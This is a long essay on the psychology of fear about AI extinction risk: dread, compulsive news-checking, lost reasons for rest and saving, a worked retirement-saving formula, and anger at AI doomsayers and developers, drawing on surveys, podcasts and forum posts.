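The formula doesn't explain why some dangers frighten people far more than others that kill as many. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet most drivers rarely think about them. In *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) grouped the qualities that shape people's reactions into two families, dread and the unknown. A table based on his article, from the university course *Honors 101*, lists these qualities. People dread a risk that is fatal, catastrophic, involuntary, unfairly distributed, hard to reduce, increasing, and dangerous to future generations. A risk belongs to the unknown family if it is new, if its effects are delayed or hard to observe, and if neither scientists nor the people exposed to it understand it well.

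Nuclear power is the table's example of a dreaded risk. When experts, students and other members of the public rated thirty activities and technologies in the 1970s, they put nuclear power at or near the worst end for every quality. The experts rated these qualities much as everyone else did, so ignorance doesn't explain the pattern well.

AI existential risk, as its believers describe it, has every quality on the dread list and most of the qualities on the other list. Almost nobody exposed to it chose to be, and the people who expect to grow rich from AI are a tiny fraction of those who could die. Slovic was writing long before AI risk became a public concern, so applying his lists to it is an inference. His "dread" also describes how people rate a risk, not how much it troubles them from day to day. Plenty of people who rated nuclear power as the most dreaded risk lived contentedly a few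 miles from a reactor. His work explains why a listener would find this danger especially horrible, but the horror could still fade after a week.

### Not knowing, and feeling responsible

Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten can differ greatly in how well they bear not knowing whether it will happen. Psychologists call this difference intolerance of uncertainty, which Freeston and colleagues define as a tendency to be upset by the unknown parts of a situation, whether or not the outcome could be bad. In one study they cite, 224 people considered everyday situations that might turn out slightly well or slightly badly, and those with more intolerance of uncertainty saw more threat in both. In another, 295 adults thought about a concern that mattered to them. The threat they saw and their dislike of uncertainty each helped predict their anxiety, but dislike of uncertainty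 was the better predictor.

AI is a miserable subject for someone like this because she doesn't know whether the danger is real, when it might arrive, or whether her own work would help, and no test will settle these questions soon. Freeston and colleagues describe several ways people try to escape uncertainty. Some over-engage by endlessly preparing, asking questions and searching the internet. Others put things off and avoid information, or make an impulsive choice just to have made one. Some waver between these courses and do none of them properly. A person who reads forecasts until two in the morning, avoids the subject for a month and then suddenly resigns from her job could fit this account at every stage. However, most of the evidence compares people at a single point in time, and none of it concerns AI.

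Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) suggests another reason why a frightening thought may persist. Salkovskis argued that people with OCD have an inflated sense of responsibility. Almost everyone occasionally thinks that the gas might be on. Most people let the thought go, but someone with OCD may feel that having thought of a possible fire makes it her job to prevent it, and that if she does nothing and the house burns down, she will be as guilty as an arsonist. So she checks the cooker, which calms her for a few minutes, until she wonders whether she looked properly.

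Heroic responsibility, under which Yudkowsky's Harry is answerable for whatever happens, has much the same structure. Someone who accepts it can't dismiss a thought about AI as merely a thought, because ignoring it becomes a choice she might have to answer for. But people with OCD typically fear a harm that is very unlikely or that one check would rule out, and their families can usually see this. Someone who feels responsible for AI risk may be surrounded by clever people who agree with her, and if she works on the problem she may have some real influence. The comparison helps explain how a sense of duty can keep a fear alive, but it doesn't show that people who fear AI have OCD.

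### The checking loop

On a 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling major world problems, host Luisa Rodriguez described what she had heard from a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Some patients had felt a kind of high when they first met the ideas, because they seemed to have learned something important that few others knew. Later they could slip into a "chronic, low-grade emergency state", with hypervigilance (constant readiness for a threat), compulsive checking of news sites and social media, and a sense that they couldn't slow down. Hypervigilance prepares the body for drastic action, and Rodriguez's guest Spencer Greenberg, co-author of the self-improvement book *The 12 Levers*, pointed out that this is unhealthy as a permanent condition and can even disturb digestion. The account is second-hand, and the therapists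 see only people who have sought help, so we can't tell from it how common this state is.

Someone sees a post about a startling new model and feels alarmed. She searches for more, partly to find out whether it is as bad as it sounds. Rodriguez suggested that watching a danger approach may feel safer than not seeing it coming. After twenty minutes she knows what there is to know and feels a little better. The next morning there is another model, or a commentator has interpreted the first one differently, and she checks again. She has learned that checking brings relief, so she does it sooner each time.

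All this exposure may not wear the fear out, even though people often get over a fear of dogs by spending time with them. Greenberg explained why with the story of a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. The friend studies the weather reports before each trip and flies only if conditions are perfect. Otherwise, he cancels or travels some other way. Every safe landing therefore teaches him only that flying is safe for people who check the weather obsessively beforehand.

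Rodriguez objected that existential risks, unlike flying, are dangerous. She answered her own objection by saying that following every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, someone who checks the news learns of no new danger and is only reminded of an old one. More usefully, he asked why, if she already knew that AI was improving quickly, she was calm a minute before she read the latest example.

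Someone afraid of flying can relax once the plane lands. People who fear an AI catastrophe get no comparable signal of safety, because they expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's. If a new model does no harm, they can still fear the next one. Even good news, such as a promising safety technique, raises the question of whether companies will use it. The available evidence can make catastrophe look less likely, but there is no single event after which they know they can stop checking.

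Searching for answers can leave a worried person less certain than before. Freeston and colleagues propose that trying to reduce uncertainty may keep people intolerant of it and make a situation seem more uncertain. After an hour of comparing experts' estimates of extinction risk, someone may know much more about the argument but be less sure what to believe.

### Whether the belief causes the distress

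Some people who fear AI risk may have been frightened or guilty before they believed in it, and then found in it something that seemed to deserve the feeling. Kaj Sotala, a longtime member of the rationalist community, gave a careful account of this in a comment on Anna Salamon's post. Taking AI seriously had made Sotala lose, among other things, the belief in having a right to rest. The same thing had happened more than once when a depressed and suicidal friend clung to Sotala for help, because it seemed wrong to rest while another person was so much worse off.

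Looking back, Sotala traced both reactions to "pre-existing parts of my mind that believed that I was worthless". The community's ideas had given those parts new evidence. Heroic responsibility was especially toxic because it implied that a friend's death would be Sotala's fault. Rejecting extreme versions of utilitarianism helped, but Sotala recovered more fully only after dealing with the older feelings. Sotala also suspected that such ideas attract people who already feel worthless, since a complete system for reasoning and acting correctly seems to offer them redemption. They hope the guilt will stop if they follow the system hard enough, but it doesn't define how much is enough.

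If Sotala is right about that attraction, a high rate of distress among rationalists wouldn't show that their beliefs had caused it. Greenberg, who called himself a born worrier on the 80,000 Hours podcast, expected people with minds like his to suffer most, but thought a subject so large, changeable and morally loaded would trouble many other kinds of people too.

Some people who have been through a period of terror about AI go much further than Sotala and hold that the terror is never really about AI. The body's alarm system evolved for dangers that call for action within minutes, so they argue that someone whose heart is pounding over a threat she can't escape by running or fighting is reacting to something else. In their view, she is carrying an old pain that she finds intolerable, and thinking about the end of the world numbs it, as drink does for an alcoholic. They don't deny that the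 risk is real, but they say she must "get sober" before she can see it clearly or do anything useful about it.

Several LessWrong readers recognised themselves in this diagnosis, and at least one still thought afterwards that AI might kill everyone. Others objected that its supporters had wrongly assumed everyone shared their history. A person can be afraid simply because she loves people who may die. Critics also objected that the theory treats disagreement as another symptom of the addiction, so no answer could count against it. They also doubted that people must heal before they can work. Someone can get as stuck on healing every old emotional wound as on saving the world, and people with plenty of unresolved fear have done good work throughout history.

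One critic challenged the claim about minutes with the case of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days, locked behind a door with a five-digit combination lock. At one second per attempt, trying all 100,000 combinations takes almost 28 hours. No particular minute matters much, but the danger is real and the prisoner should get to work. A defender of the theory replied that the prisoner needs patience and concentration, and that panic would only get in the way. The reply is sensible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original one. It shows that panic doesn't help solve a slow problem, but the prisoner could still panic for no deeper reason than wanting to live.

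Some people think catastrophe is likely and are still calm. Two readers who expected AI to wipe out humanity said the addiction theory described an inner life nothing like theirs. Another worried about not being frightened enough, since a lack of strong feeling might mean the belief wasn't sincere. As a test, this reader pictured the end of the world and felt something closer to quiet sadness than to panic. These reports show that believing in the risk isn't enough to produce dread, but the belief may still contribute to it, just as smoking is harmful even though some smokers stay healthy. Even if someone's fear stems from an unhappy childhood, the danger is no smaller.

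The most plausible reading of these accounts is that belief and vulnerability together keep the dread going, but the accounts all come from people explaining their own minds, often years later. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to measure people's anxiety and guilt before they encountered the argument and follow them afterwards.

### Dread in the general public

The people who write about their dread on LessWrong are unusual, and it is hard to tell how many others share it. Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist whom Coleman quotes from *The New York Times*, said she regularly discussed fears about AI at work, even with clients outside the technology industry. Therapists are well placed to notice new concerns, but Thompson practises where AI companies are major employers, and fears about AI include fears about jobs. The one-in-four figure that KIRO 7 published also warrants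 caution because the company behind it sells therapy.

Psychiatrists have only begun to define the problem. In the literature review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (August 2026), the Korean psychiatrist So Hye Jo concludes that AI anxiety is a stress response that can amplify a person's existing vulnerabilities and symptoms, not a separate diagnosis. That fits Sotala's account well. Jo divides AI anxiety into anxiety about keeping up with the technology, losing a job or role, losing control to systems that nobody can explain, the boundary between humans and machines, and catastrophe. Imagined scenarios, media stories and warnings from prominent experts can all strengthen anxiety about catastrophe. But Jo stresses that evidence for a causal link between AI anxiety and psychiatric symptoms is limited. In a study of 217 Romanian adults, for example, stress from using AI technology accounted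 for about 12% of the variation in anxiety. The researchers measured both at the same time, so the study can't show that one caused the other.

The usual measure of AI anxiety, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, largely omits fear of extinction. The scale, which Jo calls representative, covers learning about AI, losing work to it, society's blind spots about depending on it, and fear of humanlike machines. Someone who loses sleep every night over extinction could still get a modest score.

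A Saudi study, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024), reported much more alarming results. The researchers recruited 300 people through social media in the second half of 2023 and recorded 96% as fearing death, 93% as fearing condemnation and 87.7% as feeling guilt. They attributed all of this to AI and warned of a possible "psychological pandemic".

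Their questionnaire can't support that warning. It consists of 13 yes-or-no statements that other psychologists had written years earlier to measure existential anxiety in general. A typical one is "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." The statements as printed don't mention AI, but Alkhalifah and colleagues report that they put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of each. Even then, none mentions human extinction, and someone who fears death for the usual reasons could easily agree without giving the opening phrase much thought.

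Nearly half of the respondents, 143 people, said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. They averaged 8.62 out of 13 for existential anxiety, almost the same as the 8.65 average of the 65 people who had tried ChatGPT. AI therefore probably didn't cause much of the anxiety among those who were unaware of it. The gap was much larger between people who strongly agreed that AI might soon take their job, who averaged 9.35, and those who strongly disagreed, who averaged 5.85. That gap could reflect fear for their livelihoods or a general tendency to worry.

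The scoring also inflates the headline figure. In response to the two statements about death, 271 people agreed that they often think about it, and 185 disagreed that they are prepared for it and so feel no anxiety about it. The total of 288 is larger than either number, so it must include people who gave an anxious answer to only one statement. People may also reject the second statement without fearing death, because they are unprepared for it but simply don't think about it.

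Some of the results are hard to believe. Although the researchers had excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental disorder, 247 of the 300 respondents rejected the statement "I know life has meaning." Confusion over an English-language form seems at least as likely an explanation as despair on that scale. The reported figures are also inconsistent, since the average score works out to 9.6 from the answers to the individual statements but 8.8 from the averages for the age groups. The survey would have been far more informative if half the respondents had received the same statements without the opening phrase about AI. If that half had feared death just as often, the 96% would have reflected a general fear of death rather than any effect of AI.

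## How rest, friendship and long-term plans lose their justification

The argument for AI risk can unsettle a person even if she isn't very frightened. She may sleep well and still find that she can no longer say why she is allowed to spend an afternoon at the beach. Anna Salamon met many people in this state over the twelve years to January 2020, when she talked with "small hundreds" of people who were partway towards accepting that AI might soon transform the world or end it. She guessed that the process often disrupts people more than losing a childhood religion does.

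She meant a specific part of losing a religion. Most religious people and most atheists believe that it is worth getting out of bed in the morning and that it is all right to care about their friends. But someone who has just stopped believing in God may doubt both for a while, because God was part of their explanation for both. Working out a new explanation takes effort, since some of their other beliefs really did depend on God and they can't tell at a glance which ones.

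According to Salamon, the risk argument also disrupts habits that people had justified by assuming a fairly normal future. A good habit usually has several reasons in its favour, but people seldom need to know more than one to keep it up. When the argument undermines the reason they know, they may drop the habit before they notice the others.

### Seven things people stopped being sure of

One of Salamon's examples is buying a cup of hot cocoa. This used to be fine, because the buyer knew of nothing important to do with the money. Now she does, and she wonders whether to give up cocoa altogether or agonise over every cup, and whether buying one means she doesn't care. The last question is the most painful, because it makes a drink that costs a few dollars a test of her character. People, including Kaj Sotala, came to doubt their right to sleep and free time in the same way.

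Taking a break on purpose may not help. Salamon describes someone who has gone to the beach because it was on her to-do list, as a precaution against burnout. She has her friends, beer and a guitar, but she can't relax, and her friends' chatter sounds meaningless to her because it has nothing to do with what will happen to everyone. Ben Pace had a similar problem at university. He spent time only with people who cared about existential risk, even if he felt little connection with them. For about six months he began each meeting by listing ten to fifteen possible topics and trying to work out which were most useful and what order to discuss them in. This put many people off, and he thought at the time that he wasn't providing them with enough value.

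Honesty can also seem to lose its justification. If the whole future is at stake, doing what works can seem more important than telling the truth, and the reasons for honesty that many people learned as children can seem weak compared with extinction. But Salamon thinks many of the other reasons for honesty matter more when the stakes are high. For instance, people trying to prevent a catastrophe together need to know what is going on, and they won't if each of them lies whenever it seems helpful.

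Someone who used to learn mathematics for its own sake, or read history for fun, may feel that she is stealing those hours from whatever her friends consider relevant to AI. Two readers of the post thought that working only on what is important also makes it easy for people to fool themselves, because importance is hard to judge, while they know directly whether something interests them.

Jobs can come to seem pointless in much the same way as hobbies. A day job that used to teach someone skills now seems to help nobody while the world is in danger, and they may lose interest in their colleagues, their PhD, or their partner's work. People also lose track of what they want. One of Salamon's imagined speakers decides that happiness is what matters, concludes that the ideal future is a universe filled with one moment of a mouse's pleasure, repeated endlessly, and wonders why this doesn't feel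 inspiring.

Finally, because the subject is so important, she may stop trusting her own judgement. She may think she should pick somebody at random at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and assume that this person knows better than she does what career she should have. One commenter deferred in this way to a partner who had discovered effective altruism. After losing the argument, the commenter took a job they really didn't like. It hadn't occurred to them to say that they were still unhappy with the conclusion and wouldn't change their mind yet. They stopped only when D. H. Lawrence's novel *Women in Love* made them feel that life was too short to be miserable.

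Salamon doesn't say how many people had each problem, and those who took the argument calmly had less reason to discuss it with her. But some people who told her the risk was only abstract to them burst into tears when she asked certain questions, so people may also underestimate how much it affects them. She also thinks some of the disorientation comes from facing one's own death and the death of everything one belongs to, rather than from missing reasons.

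### Loss of faith or conversion

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired Salamon's post but suspected that accepting the risk argument is more like gaining religious faith than losing it. It would be less surprising for a new believer to give up cocoa than for someone who had lost her faith to doubt whether she may buy it. In his view, a person who accepts the argument has gained a hugely important concern that she may be able to do something about, so everything else looks worth sacrificing. He wasn't calling AI risk a religion, and he conceded that one example, no longer knowing why to get up in the morning, fits badly because converts usually do know.

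The two readings call for different kinds of help. Someone who has lost her reason for seeing friends may recover when a person who has been through the same thing points out the other reasons, and Salamon thought such conversations did help. A convert already knows why friendship is good but thinks something else is far better, so she needs a limit on the new concern, of the kind Williams and Scheffler were looking for. Mowshowitz's reading seems right about the cocoa, the mathematics and the day job, which a larger concern has outweighed. Salamon's seems better for honesty and trust in one's own judgement, though the same person could lose some reasons and have others outweighed.

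A commenter called interstice gave a less flattering explanation for why other work comes to seem pointless. Researchers outside the mainstream of AI want their work to matter, so they may favour versions of the argument in which the mainstream can't be trusted to prevent disaster. Those versions make a small group's work supremely meaningful, and everyone else's looks meaningless by comparison. The commenter thought this happened unconsciously and didn't make the ideas worthless. The explanation is a guess about motives, and the same comment notes that people inside the mainstream have the opposite bias.

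On his 20th birthday, Pace gave ten friends a half-hour slide presentation on his life plan. About a week later, he realised that it explained how to judge a plan but not how to think of one. He had chosen to publish papers on machine learning because people talked about it and it sounded acceptable, and it was a terrible choice for him. After his troubles ended, he called such difficulties transitional, because even at the time he had felt that he could solve them. He thought the whole process was "totally worth it". It had made him more competent and brought him the strongest friendships he had known. He could also enjoy arguing about politics with his mother again, after a long time when he couldn't. His account is encouraging, but he found work he cared about inside the community, and people who left it worse off are less likely to comment on LessWrong.

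### How teaching people about the risk can weaken their defences

Salamon's title refers to a danger she first noticed as a mathematics tutor. Some months into the job, she realised she had been learning to get her students to act as if her words made sense. She felt rewarded each time a student stopped showing confusion, whether or not the student had understood, so she was getting better at hiding her own failures from herself. She calls a task that trains people in this way a "reality-masking" puzzle.

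People protect themselves from nonsense by dismissing ideas that sound absurd, saying "I don't know" when they lack respectable evidence, and keeping strange beliefs away from their everyday decisions. These rough habits can also stop them from thinking seriously about AI risk, so a teacher who wants to help them consider it will tend to weaken the habits. The student may then reach a true belief about AI but become easier to fool about other things.

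Salamon thought CFAR's workshops sometimes removed a protection against living for a single goal. Participants would arrive saying they knew some pastime wasn't rational but they liked it anyway. The workshops encouraged them to make their goals more consistent, and some came to see nearly everything they valued as a means to one supreme purpose, so that even drinking a cup of cocoa needed a justification.

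One reader objected to disabling these habits only when they get in the way of accurate beliefs. Everyone thinks their beliefs are accurate, so in practice people would disable the habits all the time. It would be like letting the police search a house without a warrant as long as the owner is guilty.

Salamon guessed that the workshops were good for people who came from a stable life and went back to it. She was more worried about people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had no job, family or other anchor and were searching for meaning. If she was right, people who drop their jobs and old friends because of AI also lose some of what would keep them steady while they think about it.

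### What people have done with their savings

Plans whose benefits are decades away are especially likely to lose their justification, because they assume people will survive to enjoy them. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and reporters naturally choose striking anecdotes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* that MIRI's president, Nate Soares, told a podcast from *The Atlantic* that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for a decade. Soares puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years above one half, though he doesn't think it is inevitable. Tobes (2024) titled a personal essay about the risk *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*.

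In *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), the Chinese blog 不懂经 reprinted older reporting by Rob Price of Business Insider. One of Price's interviewees, a safety researcher he calls Henry, thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. Henry had sworn off dating to devote himself to preventing this and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. He was also planning a shelter against engineered germs, which he expected to cost less than $10,000, including three years' food. More recently, The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) described some Anthropic employees scouting remote properties for private refuges.

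Other people have changed much less. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person was still saving for retirement but spending more freely, throwing more parties and moving into an AI career. A content writer elsewhere on the forum first worried that a chatbot would take her job, then came to fear that AI would kill her. She saw no way to help, yet the thought that everyone might die soon made it extremely hard to save money, look after her mental health or find a job she liked.

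Most people who accept the risk probably carry on much as before. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet half the country has plainly not stopped making plans.

People also give up on saving for other reasons, so a lack of retirement savings is weak evidence that someone expects extinction. In 2022, a year of pandemic, inflation and war in Ukraine, Fortune reported a study by the investment company Fidelity in which 45% of workers aged 18 to 35 saw no point in saving for retirement until things returned to normal. Elon Musk calls retirement saving irrelevant because he expects AI to bring abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

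### What a 20% chance does to a pension

Musk has put the chance of doom at around 20%, and Hinton at 10 to 20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hinton also said anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess". A worked example shows how someone who accepted the 20% figure should respond.

Suppose a woman of 35 earns $50,000 a year and plans to retire at 65. If she had never heard of AI risk, she would save 15% of her pay, or $7,500 a year. She now believes that there is a 20% chance of AI killing everyone within 15 years, after which the danger will be over. Her savings will do her no good if that happens, so they are worth 80% of what she thought. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who already has twice as much to spend. On that assumption, her best plan satisfies

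*s / (1 − s) = p × s₀ / (1 − s₀)*

where *s₀* is the share of her pay she would save without the risk, *s* is the share she should save with it, and *p* is the chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen. With *s₀* at 15% and *p* at 80%, *s* comes to 12.4%. She should save about $6,190 a year, which leaves her roughly $110 more to spend each month. If she minds the prospect of a poor old age more than this, so that doubling her spending makes an extra dollar worth only a quarter as much, the share is 13.6% and she gains $57 a month.

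If she stopped saving altogether, she would be taking a much bigger risk. With a return of 4% a year above inflation, the first 15 years of contributions would supply almost two thirds of her pension pot at 65. If she skipped them and the world survived, she would have to save 42% of her pay from the age of 50 to catch up. Under the formula, it is still best to save something even at odds like Soares's. A 50% chance of catastrophe lowers the best share to about 8%, and the chance has to reach 90% before the share falls below 2%. Soares may have other reasons for his choice, and a person can have savings outside retirement accounts.

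*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a simpler rule. People estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of the normal amount. If the woman's 20% were the only chance of transformative AI, she would save 12% of her pay, almost the same as under the formula. But the rule also counts futures in which AI makes everyone rich. If she gives those another 40%, she would save only 6%. The post suggests that a careful saver might want to save somewhat more than this, and it makes an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon. According to Fore (2026), in *Despite being decades away from retirement, Gen Z is the most worried*, 51% of Generation Z fear that AI will shrink their retirement savings, and that fear is a reason to save more.

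*You can't really bet on doom* warns that people who spend everything now can ruin themselves by getting the date wrong, even if they are broadly right about the danger. Someone who expects collapse by 2030 and has no money left in 2031 is poor even if the collapse comes in 2040. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Neither of the first two people to reply had. One pointed out that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they could live a whole lifetime. The other thought that rushing through a list of things to do before superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence will take those opportunities away.

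American savers can also save for retirement without giving up access to the money they put in. A participant in the forum discussion of shorter timelines recommended a Roth account, a retirement account funded from taxed income, because savers can withdraw their contributions at any time. A commenter on the forum's copy of *No one in my org puts money in their pension* said that rules based on how much money a person has are less likely to count retirement savings.

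The change in the worked example is small because the woman is weighing her own spending now against her own spending later. If she asks instead what each dollar could do to prevent the catastrophe, the arithmetic that made an evening off so hard to justify applies equally to the pension and the cocoa. Henry's donations and his vow not to date come from his sense of what he owes, not from his estimate of the odds alone.

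### Studying and having children

Like saving for a pension, a long course of study still makes sense despite the risk. If the 20% risk is spread evenly over the 15 years, the chance of catastrophe during a four-year degree is under 6%. A student starting today could still expect about 33 of the 40 working years that would normally follow. AI gives her more reason to question what to study than whether to study, since the skill she learns may lose its value long before she retires.

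The changes AI brings could take longer than expected. *Raising children on the eve of AI*, a parent's essay, points out that it would have been premature in 1750 to stop teaching children blacksmithing or shoemaking, because factories took a while to replace the old trades. The parent expects AI to change a great deal within the children's lifetimes but doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who leaves them unprepared for a fairly normal future.

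The thought of losing a child is no easier for people who know a lot about AI. Molly Kinder, who founded an organisation concerned with AI and jobs, read the warnings of extinction in September 2026 while walking home from her children's school. According to *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), she stopped abruptly a block from where she had hugged her four-year-old goodbye, and "immediately reacted to it as a mother".

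The pension formula is of little use to people deciding whether to have children. Savings do their owner no good if nobody lives to spend them, but a child who dies at 14 has still had 14 years of life. Whether it is fair to have the child depends on how good those years are likely to be and on whether a short life can be worth starting. The parent's essay mentions a couple who faced the same question in the 1980s, when many people feared nuclear war, and asked their priest whether it was all right to have a child.

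Waiting for an answer also has a downside. If the woman in the example puts off having children until the 15 years are over, she will be 50, and there is an 80% chance that the catastrophe won't have happened. Some people in the reporting that 不懂经 reprinted had frozen their eggs, which may preserve the choice for a while but doesn't guarantee a child.

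## Anger at the message, the messengers and the developers

Some people hear the risk argument as a demand on their savings and free time, and get angry instead of giving them up or feeling guilty. They may resent the people who keep repeating the argument, or the argument itself because it seems to leave no room for anything else. People who accept the argument are often angry too, usually at the companies that keep building AI.

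### An argument that seems to win every time

One online commenter thought the danger from AI deserved to be taken extremely seriously but rejected what the argument seemed to require. The commenter objected that, by this reasoning, a horrifying scenario of low or unknown probability always outweighs certain and serious damage, so there is no limit to how much people should destroy to be safe. To the commenter, this felt like shooting a child who might grow up to be a murderer. The commenter argued that AI already saves lives, that some of those lives would be lost if it were crippled, and that neglecting its present harms would entrench injustice. The commenter preferred measures that would do good even if the danger never came, such as more money for safety research.

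The commenter also had a personal reason for refusing. After surviving serious violence, they had spent a period trusting nobody, which they came to see as worse than the violence. Organising their life around preventing the worst case looked to them like a return to that distrust.

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* contains the kind of calculation the commenter disliked. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, says a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths should count as much as the certain death of 80 million people. If the same rule applies at one in a million, or to people who may never be born, the risk outweighs almost every ordinary concern. The objection has much less force against someone who puts the risk at one in ten, because most people would go to great trouble to avoid a one in ten chance of losing everyone they know. How the calculation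 is used also matters, because a government could accept it as a reason to regulate AI without telling anyone to cancel a holiday.

In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people push back when they feel told what to do because they value being free to choose and want that freedom back when it is threatened. He called this urge reactance. Ten years later, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested the idea with signs in the men's toilets of an American university. Some signs politely asked people not to write on the walls and others flatly forbade it, and each carried the name of a senior or a minor official. The signs that forbade writing and carried the senior official's name drew the most graffiti.

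A famous scientist who tells an audience what it must do about extinction might provoke the same kind of defiance. But reactance is a better explanation for why people refuse to act than for why they decide there is no danger, since a man who scribbles on a sign may still think graffiti does harm. The men who wrote on the toilet signs were also reacting to somebody else's order, whereas many people who feel that AI risk demands something of them reached that conclusion from their own premises.

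Campbell and Kay examined that second reaction in *Solution Aversion* (2014) and argued that people become more sceptical about a problem when they dislike the solution that comes with it. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014). In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, along with a policy to deal with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or other government regulation, only 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as stated, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. Democrats answered much the same either way. Another of the studies found the same tendency among supporters of gun control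 when the problem was crime.

Many people dislike the usual remedies for AI risk, which include strict regulation, an international treaty and, for someone who feels personally obliged to act, a change of career. If solution aversion applies here, a software engineer may doubt the danger partly because believing in it would mean leaving a job she loves. Someone who already dislikes technology companies may believe in it more easily, because the remedy is to restrain them. Campbell and Kay studied neither AI nor personal sacrifice, so both examples are predictions. Researchers could test them by giving all participants the same case for the risk, telling half that the remedy would demand little of them and half that it would demand a lot, and asking how likely a catastrophe seems.

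### What critics hold against the messengers

Many critics are less interested in the argument than in who is making it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought a wave of such criticism. In one of the angrier examples, *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, security researcher Nathan Hamiel (2026) calls Coxon's prediction of imminent extinction "absolutely preposterous". He thinks people who have watched many films about murderous robots come to feel that they understand the danger and that it is likely. In his view, those who spread the idea then spend their time with others who share it, and the attention they get for alarming statements encourages them to make more.

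Hamiel thinks the AI companies are happy to spread warnings of extinction, because a product that could wipe out humanity must be powerful, and investors like powerful products. He calls this the "human extinction humble brag". It also puts pressure on the companies' leaders to match each other's warnings. If Sam Altman says that OpenAI's models could end humanity and Dario Amodei doesn't say the same about Anthropic's, OpenAI seems to have the better models.

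Hamiel also objects to the claim itself. He says listeners should ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen, and that the answer will usually be a vague story in which a superintelligent machine just works it out. He calls that "magic, not technology". Believers often reply that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. That is fair if the machine really would be so much more capable than people, but Hamiel doubts that it would. In response to worries about AI manipulating people, he adds that AI is itself easy to manipulate.

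Hamiel also distrusts the numbers. The research institute RAND could not show in any of its scenarios that AI could definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but it said it couldn't rule this out. Hamiel thinks doomers seize on such admissions, which any careful researcher would make, and inflate tiny probabilities. He also complains that a graph from a survey by the research group AI Impacts combines extinction with disempowerment. Losing power is very different from dying, and Hamiel puts the chance of disempowerment above zero. His complaint is useful to a frightened reader because the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cited also combined the two, so its results don't give the chance that everyone dies.

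PauseAI rejects the charges of hype and fanaticism. It says that many of the people sounding the alarm are scientists who gain nothing from it, and that the companies said almost nothing about the danger until May 2023. PauseAI protested outside Microsoft and OpenAI partly to make them acknowledge it. It also says that the people who worry are not a cult, because they have no single leader, rituals or dogma, but it concedes that they use a lot of jargon and that reading LessWrong can feel like reading a foreign language. Companies may still find the warnings good for business now, as Hamiel says.

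Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. One respondent in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* thought that governments using AI against their own citizens were a much greater danger than a machine out of control. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three experiments, published in 2025, by showing headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured only public concern, so they don't settle whether governments or charities have neglected those harms.

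### Resenting people who seem to be better

A messenger can annoy people just by appearing to live by a higher standard. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked meat-eaters what words came to mind when they thought of vegetarians, and 47% offered negative ones. The more a participant expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative the words tended to be. In a second study, participants who first said how vegetarians would judge meat-eaters went on to rate vegetarians lower than participants who gave their ratings first.

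The vegetarians in these studies hadn't criticised anybody. The participants imagined the criticism, much as people who hear the risk argument imagine a demand that nobody has made. If someone leaves a good job to work on AI safety, her old colleagues might become prickly when the subject comes up, even if she never suggests that they should do the same. They can relieve their discomfort by deciding that she is vain or has joined a cult. This is an inference from studies of vegetarians, and the cases differ because meat-eaters usually believe that the animals exist, while the colleagues may think the danger is imaginary and so have no reason to feel ashamed.

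How she explains herself may matter. In *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, a conference poster by Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019), people expected more reproach from a vegan who cited moral duty than from one who cited consequences, and they rated the first vegan lower. By analogy, "I think I can do more good there" might cause less offence than "it would be wrong to stay". Male participants expected more reproach than female participants did, whichever reasons the vegan gave.

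### Outrage at the developers

In one discussion among effective altruists, a contributor argued that people facing a common threat have only a few emotions available to them. Despair and general anxiety make them wait passively for disaster, like an animal playing dead. Playing dead sometimes makes a predator lose interest, the contributor argued, but it won't stop OpenAI from being reckless. Anger and a sense of betrayal make people look for allies and resist. The contributor concluded that outrage is an appropriate response if people in the AI industry are imposing outrageous risks on everyone, and that effective altruists have tried too hard to avoid outrage.

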